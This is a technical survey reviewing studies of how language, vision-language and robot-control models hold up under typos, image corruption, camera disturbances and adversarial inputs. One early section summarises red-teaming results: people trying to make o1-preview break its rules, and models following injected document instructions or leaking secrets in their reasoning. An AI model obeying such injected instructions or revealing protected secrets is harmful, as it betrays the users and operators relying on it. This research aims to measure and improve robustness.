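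A model can lose more accuracy to typos and still solve more misspelt problems. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, its accuracy rose from 42% to 90% on clean maths problems and from 40% to 70% on problems with swapped letters, so the loss from typos grew from 2 percentage points to 20. A model that does poorly on clean inputs has little accuracy to lose, which also affects relative corruption error for images.

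Reasoning might amplify the effect of a typo by building on an early misreading. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested something similar by inserting mistakes into partly worked solutions. When one line contained a false calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy, but larger models lost much less. An unneeded change of units, which left the mathematics valid, still lowered accuracy by more than 5% even in mid-sized models. The question itself was undamaged, so a model could check the false line against it. When the typo is in the question, the model has no correct version to check against, which may be why size and reasoning give less protection there.

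### Reasoning for longer under attack

Longer reasoning has worked better against adversaries. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on inputs that an adversary partly controlled. They increased the computation the models spent on reasoning, without adversarial training for these tasks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, the adversary's success rate often fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In a separate test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

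More reasoning gave little protection when the rule was ambiguous, as it was for some requests where even people disagreed about whether an answer would be harmful. A model can use extra time to apply a clear rule more carefully, but not to resolve ambiguity in the rule itself.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Their results agree with OpenAI's when only the final answers are judged. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored unwanted instructions in a document about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. Its success at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

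The reverse appeared when they scored the reasoning text itself. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning contained nothing the adversary wanted fell from about 90% to below 20% in the test with unwanted instructions. A longer text gives more chances for something unsafe to appear. If each token carries a risk of at least *p*, then after *L* tokens

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe token})\ \ge\ 1-(1-p)^L.$$

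If each token carries a 0.01% risk, the probability of at least one occurrence is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. This calculation concerns what appears in the reasoning and does not imply that the final answer gets worse. Wu and colleagues point out that the practical harm depends on what the adversary wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, whatever the final answer, but an unwanted instruction that the model mentions and then rejects may do no harm.

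Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. If a model can use outside tools while it reasons, a mistake can have consequences before the final answer. In a simulation of this with one open model, robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation helps a model more when its training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model has to understand a damaged input well enough to follow instructions about it before it can use more time to follow them carefully. In tests on models that answer questions about pictures, adding an instruction to resist the attack made a successful attack much harder against a model with extensive adversarial training, but gave no protection to one without such training.

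McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis fits part of the typo evidence. Gemma handled realistic typos better than random ones, and typos generally did less harm in English than in languages whose scripts are less common in training data. But they did not test typos, and GPT-5.4's results don't match the simplest version of their idea, which predicts that extra reasoning should have helped because a model trained on web text has presumably been trained on many misspelt words.

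A difference between the tasks may explain this. In the clear-cut attacks on o1, the original question and the rule for answering it were still in the input, and longer reasoning could help the model separate them from the surrounding text it should ignore. A typo can remove part of the question. A misspelt ordinary word often leaves enough information to recover it, but if a typo changes a number, neither more reasoning nor similar training data can restore the original.

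This suggests that reasoning should help most with misspelt words when the numbers are intact. Zhao and colleagues partly tested this on 60 competition maths problems in each of five languages. They kept typos out of the numbers, but the accuracy of Qwen models still generally fell as the typo rate rose, although larger models were more robust. They did not compare short and long reasoning on these problems, while Zhu and colleagues compared reasoning settings but let typos change the numbers.

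## Vision-language models answering questions about damaged images

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. In most current designs, an image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, and a language model processes these vectors together with the question. Damage to the picture may affect a vision-language model less than an image classifier, because the model can also use the wording of the question and general knowledge. For the same reason, a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model used the picture.

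*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. It altered the pictures in 49 ways. Forty-two of these had three levels of severity and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, had only one, giving 133 settings compared with 75 in ImageNet-C. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which need specialist knowledge and reasoning. The main results come from nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

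### Subtracting what a model can guess

A question about the colour of a fire engine rarely needs the picture, and a model that answers it correctly will seem robust to any damage. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran each model with the pictures removed. The visual gain is the accuracy that the picture adds:

$$\text{VG}=\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}.$$

The relative corruption error for a change *c* at severity *s* is the share of this gain that the damage removes:

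$$\text{RCE}_{c,s}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{c,s}}{\text{VG}}\times 100\%.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich use the same name for a different quantity, which divides a model's loss by AlexNet's. Here the denominator is how much the model itself gains from seeing the picture. A value of 0% means the damage does not reduce the model's performance, and 100% means the model does no better than it would without a picture.

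The table works through both measures for Qwen3-VL-4B, using the most harmful of the 133 settings on each question set.

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy without the picture | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Visual gain, in points | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Largest drop, in points | 26.3 | 7.4 |
| Damaged accuracy as a share of clean accuracy | 70% | 77% |
| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

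On MMBench, the worst damage removes a little over half of the accuracy the model gains from having the image, and on MMMU-Pro it removes all of that gain. The model looks more robust on MMMU-Pro because it keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy there, but it would keep about 77% of that accuracy with no image.

An error above 100% means that the damaged picture is worse than no picture, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference between 7.4 and 7.1 points comes from only one or two questions. A small visual gain also magnifies chance differences. Averaged over all 133 settings, Qwen3-VL-4B has a relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, which corresponds to an accuracy improvement of only half a point. The measure is more reliable on MMBench, where the average visual gain is 46.7 points, compared with 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

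### Harm that does not match appearance

Most mild damage had little effect on accuracy. On MMBench, accuracy fell by at most one point in 304 of the 378 pairings of a model with a mild change. A few changes caused most of the large losses, as the average drops for two of the families show.

| Change | Qwen3-VL: mild, medium, severe | InternVL3.5: mild, medium, severe |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the picture | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
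| Elastic stretching | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6, 4.7, 10.9 | 1.6, 7.2, 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

Mild glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 points. Cutting the brightness to a tenth lowered them by only 1.6 points, although the picture then looks almost black. The paper also reports that this darkening lowered the Qwen models' scores by 4.0 points, which is hard to reconcile with the lower average. Even 4.0 is well below the 7.0 points those models lost to mild glass blur.

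Darkening a picture harms a model far less than a person would expect from looking at it, partly because a computer can use differences in brightness that people can hardly see. A picture at a tenth of its brightness still has about 25 of its original 255 steps between darkest and brightest, and objects keep their outlines and positions.

The severity labels account for another part. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels and smooths the result, and the published settings change only the amount of smoothing. If the swapping is equally strong at every level, even the "mild" version is thoroughly scrambled. Extra smoothing may then hide some of the scrambling, which would explain why glass blur does less harm at higher severity levels. The benchmark's designers chose the three levels separately for each type of change, so the labels are not comparable across types.

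Saxena and colleagues also checked whether harm rises with severity within each type of change. It did not rise in the expected order in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals are real model behaviour because fixed random seeds make every result repeatable. But fixed seeds don't remove the chance involved in selecting the questions. If a change had no real effect, chance alone would put three different scores out of order five times in six. Average harm still rises with severity. On MMBench, the mean relative corruption error was 1.6% for mild changes, 4.0% for medium and 9.7% for severe. Severity therefore predicts harm fairly well within most single types of damage, but it is a poor way to compare types.

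Two simple edits also lowered scores sharply on MMBench. Scores fell by 10.3 points when the picture was turned upside down and by 10.1 when its colours were inverted, compared with 6.9 for a left-right flip and 3.2 for removing all colour. Some of this loss may come from the scoring, because the benchmark keeps the original answers for every altered picture. If a question asks who is standing on the left, a left-right flip reverses the correct answer, and a model that reads the new picture properly gets no credit.

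### Image patches and resizing

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how encoders divide a picture into patches. An encoder learns what patches of ordinary photographs look like. Darkening or compression leaves each edge in place, but glass blur and elastic stretching rearrange the contents of patches, and resizing changes the fine pattern of pixels inside them. The resulting vectors may then no longer match what the model learned.

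This remains a hypothesis, since no experiment in the paper isolates the effect of patches. It does not easily explain why rotating a picture by 30 degrees, which also moves its contents from one patch to another, is not among the five most harmful severe changes for any of the nine models on MMBench. Loss of fine detail alone does not explain the pattern either, because heavy JPEG compression also removes fine detail but lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than a point. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by shifting pictures by part of a patch, or by applying the same distortions to encoders that differ only in patch size.

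Enlarging a picture by a factor of six was the most harmful change on MMBench for all nine models, lowering scores by 26 to 34 points, although enlargement need not destroy any information. Shrinking a picture to 15% of its size in each direction discards about 98% of the pixels, but lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 4.9 points. The enlargement result is the hardest to interpret because the benchmark specifies only the scale factor. The models may have received the whole enlarged picture, a version that their own software shrank again, or a piece cropped to the original size. A crop would remove most of the scene, so the loss would come from missing information. Until somebody separates these possibilities, the result is a good reason to test the resizing software along with the model, but weak evidence about how models process patches.

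### Model size and compression

Model size predicts robustness poorly across families. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B lost an average of 3.9% of its visual gain, less than Gemma-3-12B (6.4%) or InternVL3.5-14B (6.0%). Families also have different weaknesses. Severe shot noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by 5.1.

Larger models sometimes lost less than smaller ones in the same family. The average loss fell with size from 7.7% to 6.5% to 6.0% across the three InternVL models, and from 5.5% to 4.4% across the two Molmo models. The three Qwen models lost 3.9%, 5.2% and 3.5%, in order of size, but the largest uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so its size depends on which parameters are counted. Two or three models per family are too few to establish a trend.

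Phones and other small devices often run compressed models, which store each parameter with fewer bits. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 pictures and compared a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, a model with about a fifteenth as many parameters. Both lost 3 points. The 16-bit version of Qwen lost none, which suggests compression makes a model more sensitive to blur.

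The choice of questions weakens that conclusion. Erol used only questions that the 4-bit model and SmolVLM2 had both answered correctly on clean pictures, so their scores started at 100% and could only fall. The 16-bit model started at 97%, so new correct answers could offset its new errors. Three questions out of 100 are too few to outweigh this bias.

On 2,000 questions about undamaged pictures, the 4-bit model's average confidence was 0.999, but it answered only 55.6% of them correctly. A system designed to abstain only when this confidence was low would almost never abstain on these questions.

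### Reasoning before answering

The models that Saxena and colleagues tested include two "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The table compares them with the ordinary versions, whose average losses are calculated from their visual gain and mean relative corruption error.

| Question set and model | Clean accuracy | Average loss, in points | Largest loss, in points |
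|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, 4B ordinary | 88.4% | 1.9 | 26.3 |
| MMBench, 4B thinking | 89.3% | 1.8 | 29.5 |
| MMBench, 8B ordinary | 90.2% | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| MMBench, 8B thinking | 91.1% | 3.0 | 30.8 |
| MMMU-Pro, 4B ordinary | 31.5% | −0.5 | 7.4 |
| MMMU-Pro, 4B thinking | 43.5% | 2.5 | 19.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, 8B ordinary | 35.2% | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, 8B thinking | 50.0% | 3.8 | 23.1 |

Thinking made little difference to how much accuracy the models lost on damaged images in MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, the thinking models lost more accuracy than the non-thinking ones but were still much more accurate on average. Across all the damaged settings, the 8B thinking model averaged about 46% and the non-thinking one 35%.

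Under the worst damage, that advantage almost disappeared. The 8B thinking model fell to 26.9% and the ordinary one to 26.2%, while the 4B thinking model fell to 24.4% and the ordinary one to 24.1%. These scores are close to what the ordinary models achieve without a picture. Reasoning seems to help a model use what it has seen, but it cannot make up for a picture the model can no longer read. A similar reason may explain why longer reasoning did not protect GPT-5.4 from typos.

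### Clear pictures with irrelevant content

The difference between thinking and ordinary models is more consistent when the picture is clear but contains something irrelevant. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true, plausible content that was unrelated to the question and didn't cover anything needed for the answer. People designed the first 100 additions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then used these examples to write editing instructions for an image generator, and people checked every result. The final benchmark included 506 of the 800 original pictures, mostly charts, diagrams and other images from mathematics and general reasoning tests.

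| Model | Original pictures | With irrelevant content | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

On the altered pictures, the scores of all six reasoning models fell further than those of the ordinary models they came from. Only MMR1 still scored higher than its ordinary counterpart. The difference for Qwen3-VL-8B alone is about 14 questions and could be due to chance. All six comparisons agree, which is better evidence, although five of them share the same ordinary model and so are not independent.

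Ordinary damage did not separate reasoning models from their ordinary counterparts in this way. Sun and colleagues applied 20 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and weather, to eight question sets. When a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart had both answered a question correctly on the clean picture, the damage caused either both or neither to make an error 91% of the time. This supports the finding in VLM-RobustBench that reasoning neither prevents nor greatly increases most losses from damage. The weakness to irrelevant content is more like that of language models that wrongly subtracted the small kiwis in a maths problem.

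Sun and colleagues propose that the model brings the irrelevant content into its chain of reasoning and then treats it as evidence. GPT-5 mentioned the added content in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its correct ones, and the other models showed the same tendency. These figures are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because difficult questions could lead a model both to mention more of the picture and to make more mistakes. Removing the mention from the reasoning and letting the model continue would be a stronger test.

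### Scientific diagrams and closed models

VLM-RobustBench, Erol's blur test and the part of Sun and colleagues' work that uses ordinary damage cover only open models. Their results may not carry over to the leading models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not release those models' weights. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) included three closed models in tests on chemistry and mathematics questions. They blurred the pictures, lowered the contrast, rotated them by up to 20 degrees or cropped them around the centre. In a separate test, they cut increasingly large parts from one side. The table shows accuracy on chemistry questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

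| Model | Clean | Average over damaged pictures | Average with one side removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (open) | 87.2% | 84.2% | 71.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B (open) | 85.1% | 84.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 85.1% | 80.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 58.5% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) | 58.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% |

The open models' results match those of VLM-RobustBench in two respects. Size was again a poor predictor of robustness, since InternVL2.5-8B lost less accuracy to ordinary damage than a model nine times its size. Robustness to one kind of damage also did not predict robustness to another, as InternVL2.5-8B lost half its accuracy when one side of the picture was missing.

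The closed models' scores are much harder to trust. Claude Opus 4.7 did better with part of the picture missing than with the whole picture. On a harder set of chemistry questions called MMJEE, it scored 0% on whole pictures and 13.6% on incomplete ones. Rehman and Shafique say an error in their software did not cause this, but they leave the cause open. The MMJEE percentages fit a set of only about 46 questions, so one answer is worth more than 2 points. Four of the seven models scored 1 to 5 points higher on damaged MMJEE pictures. There is also no score without pictures, so nobody can calculate the visual gain or tell whether a model that withstands damage was using the diagrams at all.

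Cropping a diagram often removes information that no model could recover. In the published counts, about one in eight failures after cropping involved missing or obscured labels for answer options printed in the picture. A model could solve such a problem and still be unable to identify the correct letter. As with a typo that changes 48 apples to 84, the damaged input lacks information needed to give the expected answer.

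### Restoring the picture first

A model could also try to repair the picture before it answers. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-U1*, built such a system from BAGEL, a model that can both read and generate images. They trained it in three stages:

1. The model learns to produce the clean version of a damaged picture, using examples from ImageNet-C.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards restorations that closely resemble the original.
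3. The model learns to answer questions with both the damaged and the restored picture in front of it.

The second stage uses two rewards. One compares small regions of the restored and original pictures for brightness, contrast and structure, and averages the results. The other uses CLIP to turn each picture into a vector and measures the similarity *s* of the two vectors, giving a reward of

$$e^{-\alpha(1-s)},$$

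where α sets how quickly the reward falls as the pictures come to differ in content. Tang and colleagues report that the system outperformed earlier robust models on R-Bench, a benchmark of real-world image damage, at every intensity. They also found that better restorations led to better answers.

Restoration can help when the information is still in the picture but the model misreads it. It cannot bring back what the damage destroyed, because the system computes the new picture from the damaged one and from patterns it learned in training. Suppose a blurred speed sign could show either 30 or 80, and two-thirds of the signs that look like this when blurred show 30. A sharp restoration has to show one number, and if the system always chooses 30, it will be wrong a third of the time. The restored picture will not show that the number was uncertain.

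The two rewards do little to prevent this kind of invention. If the sign fills one of 400 regions and the wrong number lowers that region's similarity from 1 to 0.2, the average falls by only 0.002. CLIP's vector represents the whole picture, so it may hardly change either. A restoration can therefore receive almost the maximum reward even if the detail needed to answer the question is wrong. The diffusion denoisers used for certified robustness can invent detail in a similar way.

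Keeping the damaged picture beside the restored one is a sensible precaution, since the model can check whether a number in the restored picture is consistent with the blur in the damaged one. But Tang and colleagues intend the restored picture to be the main source and the damaged one to settle ambiguities, and average benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how often the model detects an invented detail. A suitable test would use pictures too damaged for the answer to be recovered and count how often the model declines to answer. The test should also use kinds of damage outside the fifteen in ImageNet-C, because a system trained to reverse those may do much worse on others, as happened with the augmentation methods that Mintun and colleagues examined.

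## Robots acting on disturbed camera images

A robot that misreads a damaged camera image moves its arm to the wrong place, and its next image shows the result, such as a cup it has knocked over. Because the robot's actions determine its later inputs, a low error rate on single images can become a high failure rate over a whole task. Errors don't build up this way when a vision-language model answers separate questions about damaged images, since each question starts afresh.

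### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes *T* steps, and each step carries a probability *p* of an error that the robot cannot undo. If the steps are independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{success})=(1-p)^T.$$

If errors are independent and any one of them causes failure, a robot with a 0.1% chance of error per step completes a 300-step task 74% of the time, and one with a 0.5% chance completes it 22% of the time. A robot that was right 99.5% of the time at each step would therefore fail most of these tasks, although the same accuracy would be excellent for an image classifier.

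Camera damage often breaks the independence assumption, because a smear on the lens appears in every frame. Suppose the lens is dirty in one run in four, and the error probability per step is 2% in those runs and zero in the others. The average is still 0.5%, but nearly all the dirty-lens runs fail and all the others succeed, so the success rate is 75% instead of 22%.

The success rate also depends on whether the robot can recover from its mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 0.5% of steps but can undo four out of five, only 0.1% of steps bring an unrecoverable error, and the success rate rises from 22% to 74%. But a policy (a rule for choosing actions) learns little about how to recover if its training demonstrations all went well.

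In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the total error of a policy that imitates demonstrations can grow with the square of the task's length. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step and never recovers from one, it spends an average of 41 steps off course in a 300-step task and 149 in a 600-step task. If each error affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.6.

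### Restoring the image before the policy uses it

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (February 2026), Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues damaged the simulated camera images, then added a network to restore them before they reached the model. They tested π0.5, a leading model from the company Physical Intelligence, and SmolVLA, a smaller open model. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-10, a group of ten long tasks.

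| Camera image | π0.5 | π0.5 with restoration | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 89% | 43% | 33% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% | 79% | 13% | 4% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% | 89% | 1% | 15% |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% | 87% | 0% | 3% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% | 11% | 15% |

To make the training data, they recorded one successful run of each task, split it into frames and damaged the frames with the same five corruptions. This gave 27,310 pairs of damaged and clean images for LIBERO. The restoration network learned to minimise

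$$10\,\|x-\hat x\|_1+\big(1-\text{SSIM}(x,\hat x)\big)+0.05\,L_{\text{adv}},$$

where *x* is the clean image and *x̂* the restored one. The first term measures the difference in pixel values. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure. The last term comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell restored images from real ones while the restoration network learns to fool it. Pixel differences alone tend to produce blurry restorations, and the discriminator penalises blur.

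Black lines over half the image cut π0.5's success from 90% to 2%, but restoring the images brought it back to 87%. The damaged images must therefore have contained nearly everything the policy needed, and almost all of the loss was avoidable.

The black square differs because it hides part of the scene completely, so the restoration network can only estimate what is missing, as with the blurred speed sign. The estimate may be good enough when objects usually stand in the same places, but it could send the arm to the wrong spot in an unfamiliar kitchen. The experiment cannot show how often this would happen, because it used the same tasks and kinds of damage for training and testing.

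Restoration also hurt performance in some conditions. Under Gaussian noise, π0.5 fell from 87% to 79%, although Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues describe this as a recovery. SmolVLA lost 10 points on clean LIBERO images. On Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks, it did better with restoration under all five corruptions but fell from 58% to 47% on clean images. The researchers suggest that a small policy copes badly with the slight changes restoration makes to every image, and propose running the restoration network only when the system detects damage.

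### Moved cameras, changed lighting and noise in simulation

A clear image can also mislead a robot if the camera has moved. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models while varying seven conditions in LIBERO, including the main camera's position, the lighting and the image quality. The table shows success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Undisturbed | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Noise or blur |
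|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 51.4% |
| π0, the predecessor of π0.5 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 25.3% |

Moving the camera usually hides little of the scene, but it changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room. A policy that has only used one viewpoint can misjudge where to reach. Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. The camera can be up to twice as far away, or swing around the scene by tens of degrees.

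A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand and the benchmark doesn't change where it is mounted. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with black frames, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43 to 67% of the time. When both images were black, success fell almost to zero.

Rewriting the instructions had surprisingly little effect on the models' performance, mainly because their actions depended little on the instructions. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models tended to repeat the movements they had learned for the soup.

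Two disturbances together tended to lower a policy's success rate more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if each one alone left a policy with 80% of its original success rate, multiplying the two would predict 64% for the pair. Most benchmarks, including the corruption tests for photographs, apply one disturbance at a time.

Results since then are higher but uneven. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (May 2026), which describes movements relative to the current view instead of in fixed room coordinates, reported 69.7% success with a moved camera, 98.3% with changed lighting and 84.0% with image noise. *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 98.2% on undisturbed tasks but only 60.9% with a moved camera, 14.9 points behind the best competitor. *DIVA* (2026) counts 1,599 camera variants in the benchmark, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance explains little of this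 gap.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 disturbances, covering every stage from camera to motor, at three strengths. The models' average success rates fell from 79–97% without disturbances to 40–63% with them. Covering part of the image did the most harm, with models keeping an average of 33% of their clean success rate. Motion blur affected models very differently. π0.5 kept 67% of its clean success rate under mild blur and 0.5% under strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at every strength.

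Blur lowered success by a third, but stronger blur did not lower it further, which is suspicious. Even very mild disturbances often lowered success by about as much, so something else about the disturbed runs may have contributed. The comparisons between strengths are therefore more trustworthy than the total losses.

Most of these tests set the disturbance before the robot starts, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds disturbances during the task. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) adds late camera frames and inconsistent views from different cameras. A late frame can be sharp and still show a cup where it was before the robot moved it.

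### Physical robots

There is much less evidence from physical robots. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, tested three models on a two-armed robot that had to pick up objects, throw a small basketball, pour water and pack a doll into a box. They added noise and blur to the images in software, and smeared oil on the lens or put a plastic cover over it. Their own model, StableVLA, has a modified connection between the image encoder and the language model that is designed to suppress image features that vary independently of the rest. They did not train it on the corruptions. The table averages their published results over the four tasks.

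| Model | Clean | Noise | Blur | Oil | Plastic cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 83% | 21% | 57% | 63% | 53% |
| VLA-Adapter, the model StableVLA modifies | 58% | 8% | 23% | 35% | 20% |
| StableVLA | 60% | 33% | 47% | 50% | 48% |

StableVLA's success rate fell the least when images were disturbed, as Fu and colleagues emphasise. But its success rate on clean images was 23 points below π0.5's, and π0.5 still succeeded more often with blur, oil or a plastic cover. StableVLA's advantage over VLA-Adapter is more convincing, because the two had similar success rates on clean images. Each task had only ten trials per setting, so the averages for oil and the plastic cover have standard errors of 6 to 8 points.

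π0.5 lost about 62 points to noise on the physical robot, compared with 3 points in the LIBERO experiment of Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues, although the noise was of broadly similar strength. The tasks, cameras and training data all differed, so the cause is unclear. Such a large difference is a good reason not to read a simulated success rate as a forecast for a particular robot. Simulation may be better at predicting which changes do more harm. *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that its simulated results predicted relative changes in performance on real robots, with some gaps remaining.

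### Using earlier images to cover for a bad one

A robot has one advantage over an image classifier, which is that it has usually had a good view of the scene a moment earlier. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy readings, combines a prediction from earlier readings with each new one. Suppose the quantity is the position of a cup along a table. If the prediction has error variance *P* and the sensor's error variance is *R*, the filter moves its estimate towards the new reading by the fraction

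$$K=\frac{P}{P+R}.$$

With *P* = 1 and an assumed *R* of 1, the weight is 0.5. If the sensor's true variance is *R*′ and its errors are independent of the prediction's, the estimate has an error variance of

$$(1-K)^2P+K^2R'.$$

| Weight on the reading | Error variance, sensor variance 1 | Error variance, sensor variance 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the reading) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

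If fog raises the sensor's variance to 9 and the filter still uses a weight of 0.5, its error variance is 2.5, which is worse than ignoring the reading. The correct weight of 0.1 gives an error variance of 0.9, so even a poor reading is slightly useful. The filter also computes its own uncertainty from the assumed variance, so it would estimate an error variance of 0.5 when the true value is 2.5. The same problem arises with two sensors, except that here the filter's memory replaces the good sensor.

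More readings help only if their errors differ. Suppose the cup stays still and the filter takes nine readings, each with an error variance of 9. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and even the filter with the wrong setting reaches an error variance of 0.82. If a bent camera mount shifts all nine readings by the same amount, the error variance rises to 7.3. The variance the filter calculates for its own estimate still shrinks with each reading, even as the estimate moves towards the wrong position.

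Many vision-language-action models have no explicit filter, but their plans can serve as a short memory. A model typically plans a series of movements, carries out only the beginning and then makes a new plan from a new image. The unused end of the old plan covers the same moments as the beginning of the new one. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, use this overlap in SALT, a test-time adaptation method for images that deteriorate during a task. SALT adjusts a few of the policy's parameters to bring its plan from the damaged image closer to the unused end of the old plan, then replans with the adjusted policy. The end of that plan becomes the next target.

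The leftover plan is a little out of date, but it was closer than a plan made from the damaged image to what the policy would have planned with a clean image. In tests on 1,000 moments when damage began, it was about half as far away (0.64 against 1.29). In simulation, SALT raised average success under blur and fog from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Lee and colleagues also tested SmolVLA on a physical arm, giving partial credit for partly finished tasks. SALT raised the score from 0.46 to 0.61 under digital blur and fog, and from 0.51 to 0.62 when they switched off the lights or covered a camera with mesh.

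SALT made almost no difference when the damage was present from the first image, because there was no clean plan to use. The plans must also match in time, since shifting the leftover plan by four movements removed the whole benefit.

### Policies trained against worst-case observations

An adversary who can alter a robot's observations can choose the moment at which an error costs most. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, studied this for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In their model, the adversary replaces the true state *s* with a false observation *ŝ* from a permitted set *B*(*s*), but the world continues from the true state. The value of a policy π, meaning the total reward it can expect under the strongest attack,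 then satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The policy picks its action *a* from the false observation, while the next state *s*′ and the reward *R* depend on the true one. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because *V* also appears on the right, the adversary takes all future rewards into account. It may accept a harmless step now to steer the robot towards a fall later.

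Without an adversary, there is always a best policy that needs no randomness. This is not guaranteed when an adversary can falsify observations. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which acting at random beats every deterministic policy, since false observations cannot mislead a policy that ignores them. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state.

They then bound the damage. If *D* is the most that a permitted false observation can change the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, an attack lowers the expected reward by at most

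$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D,$$

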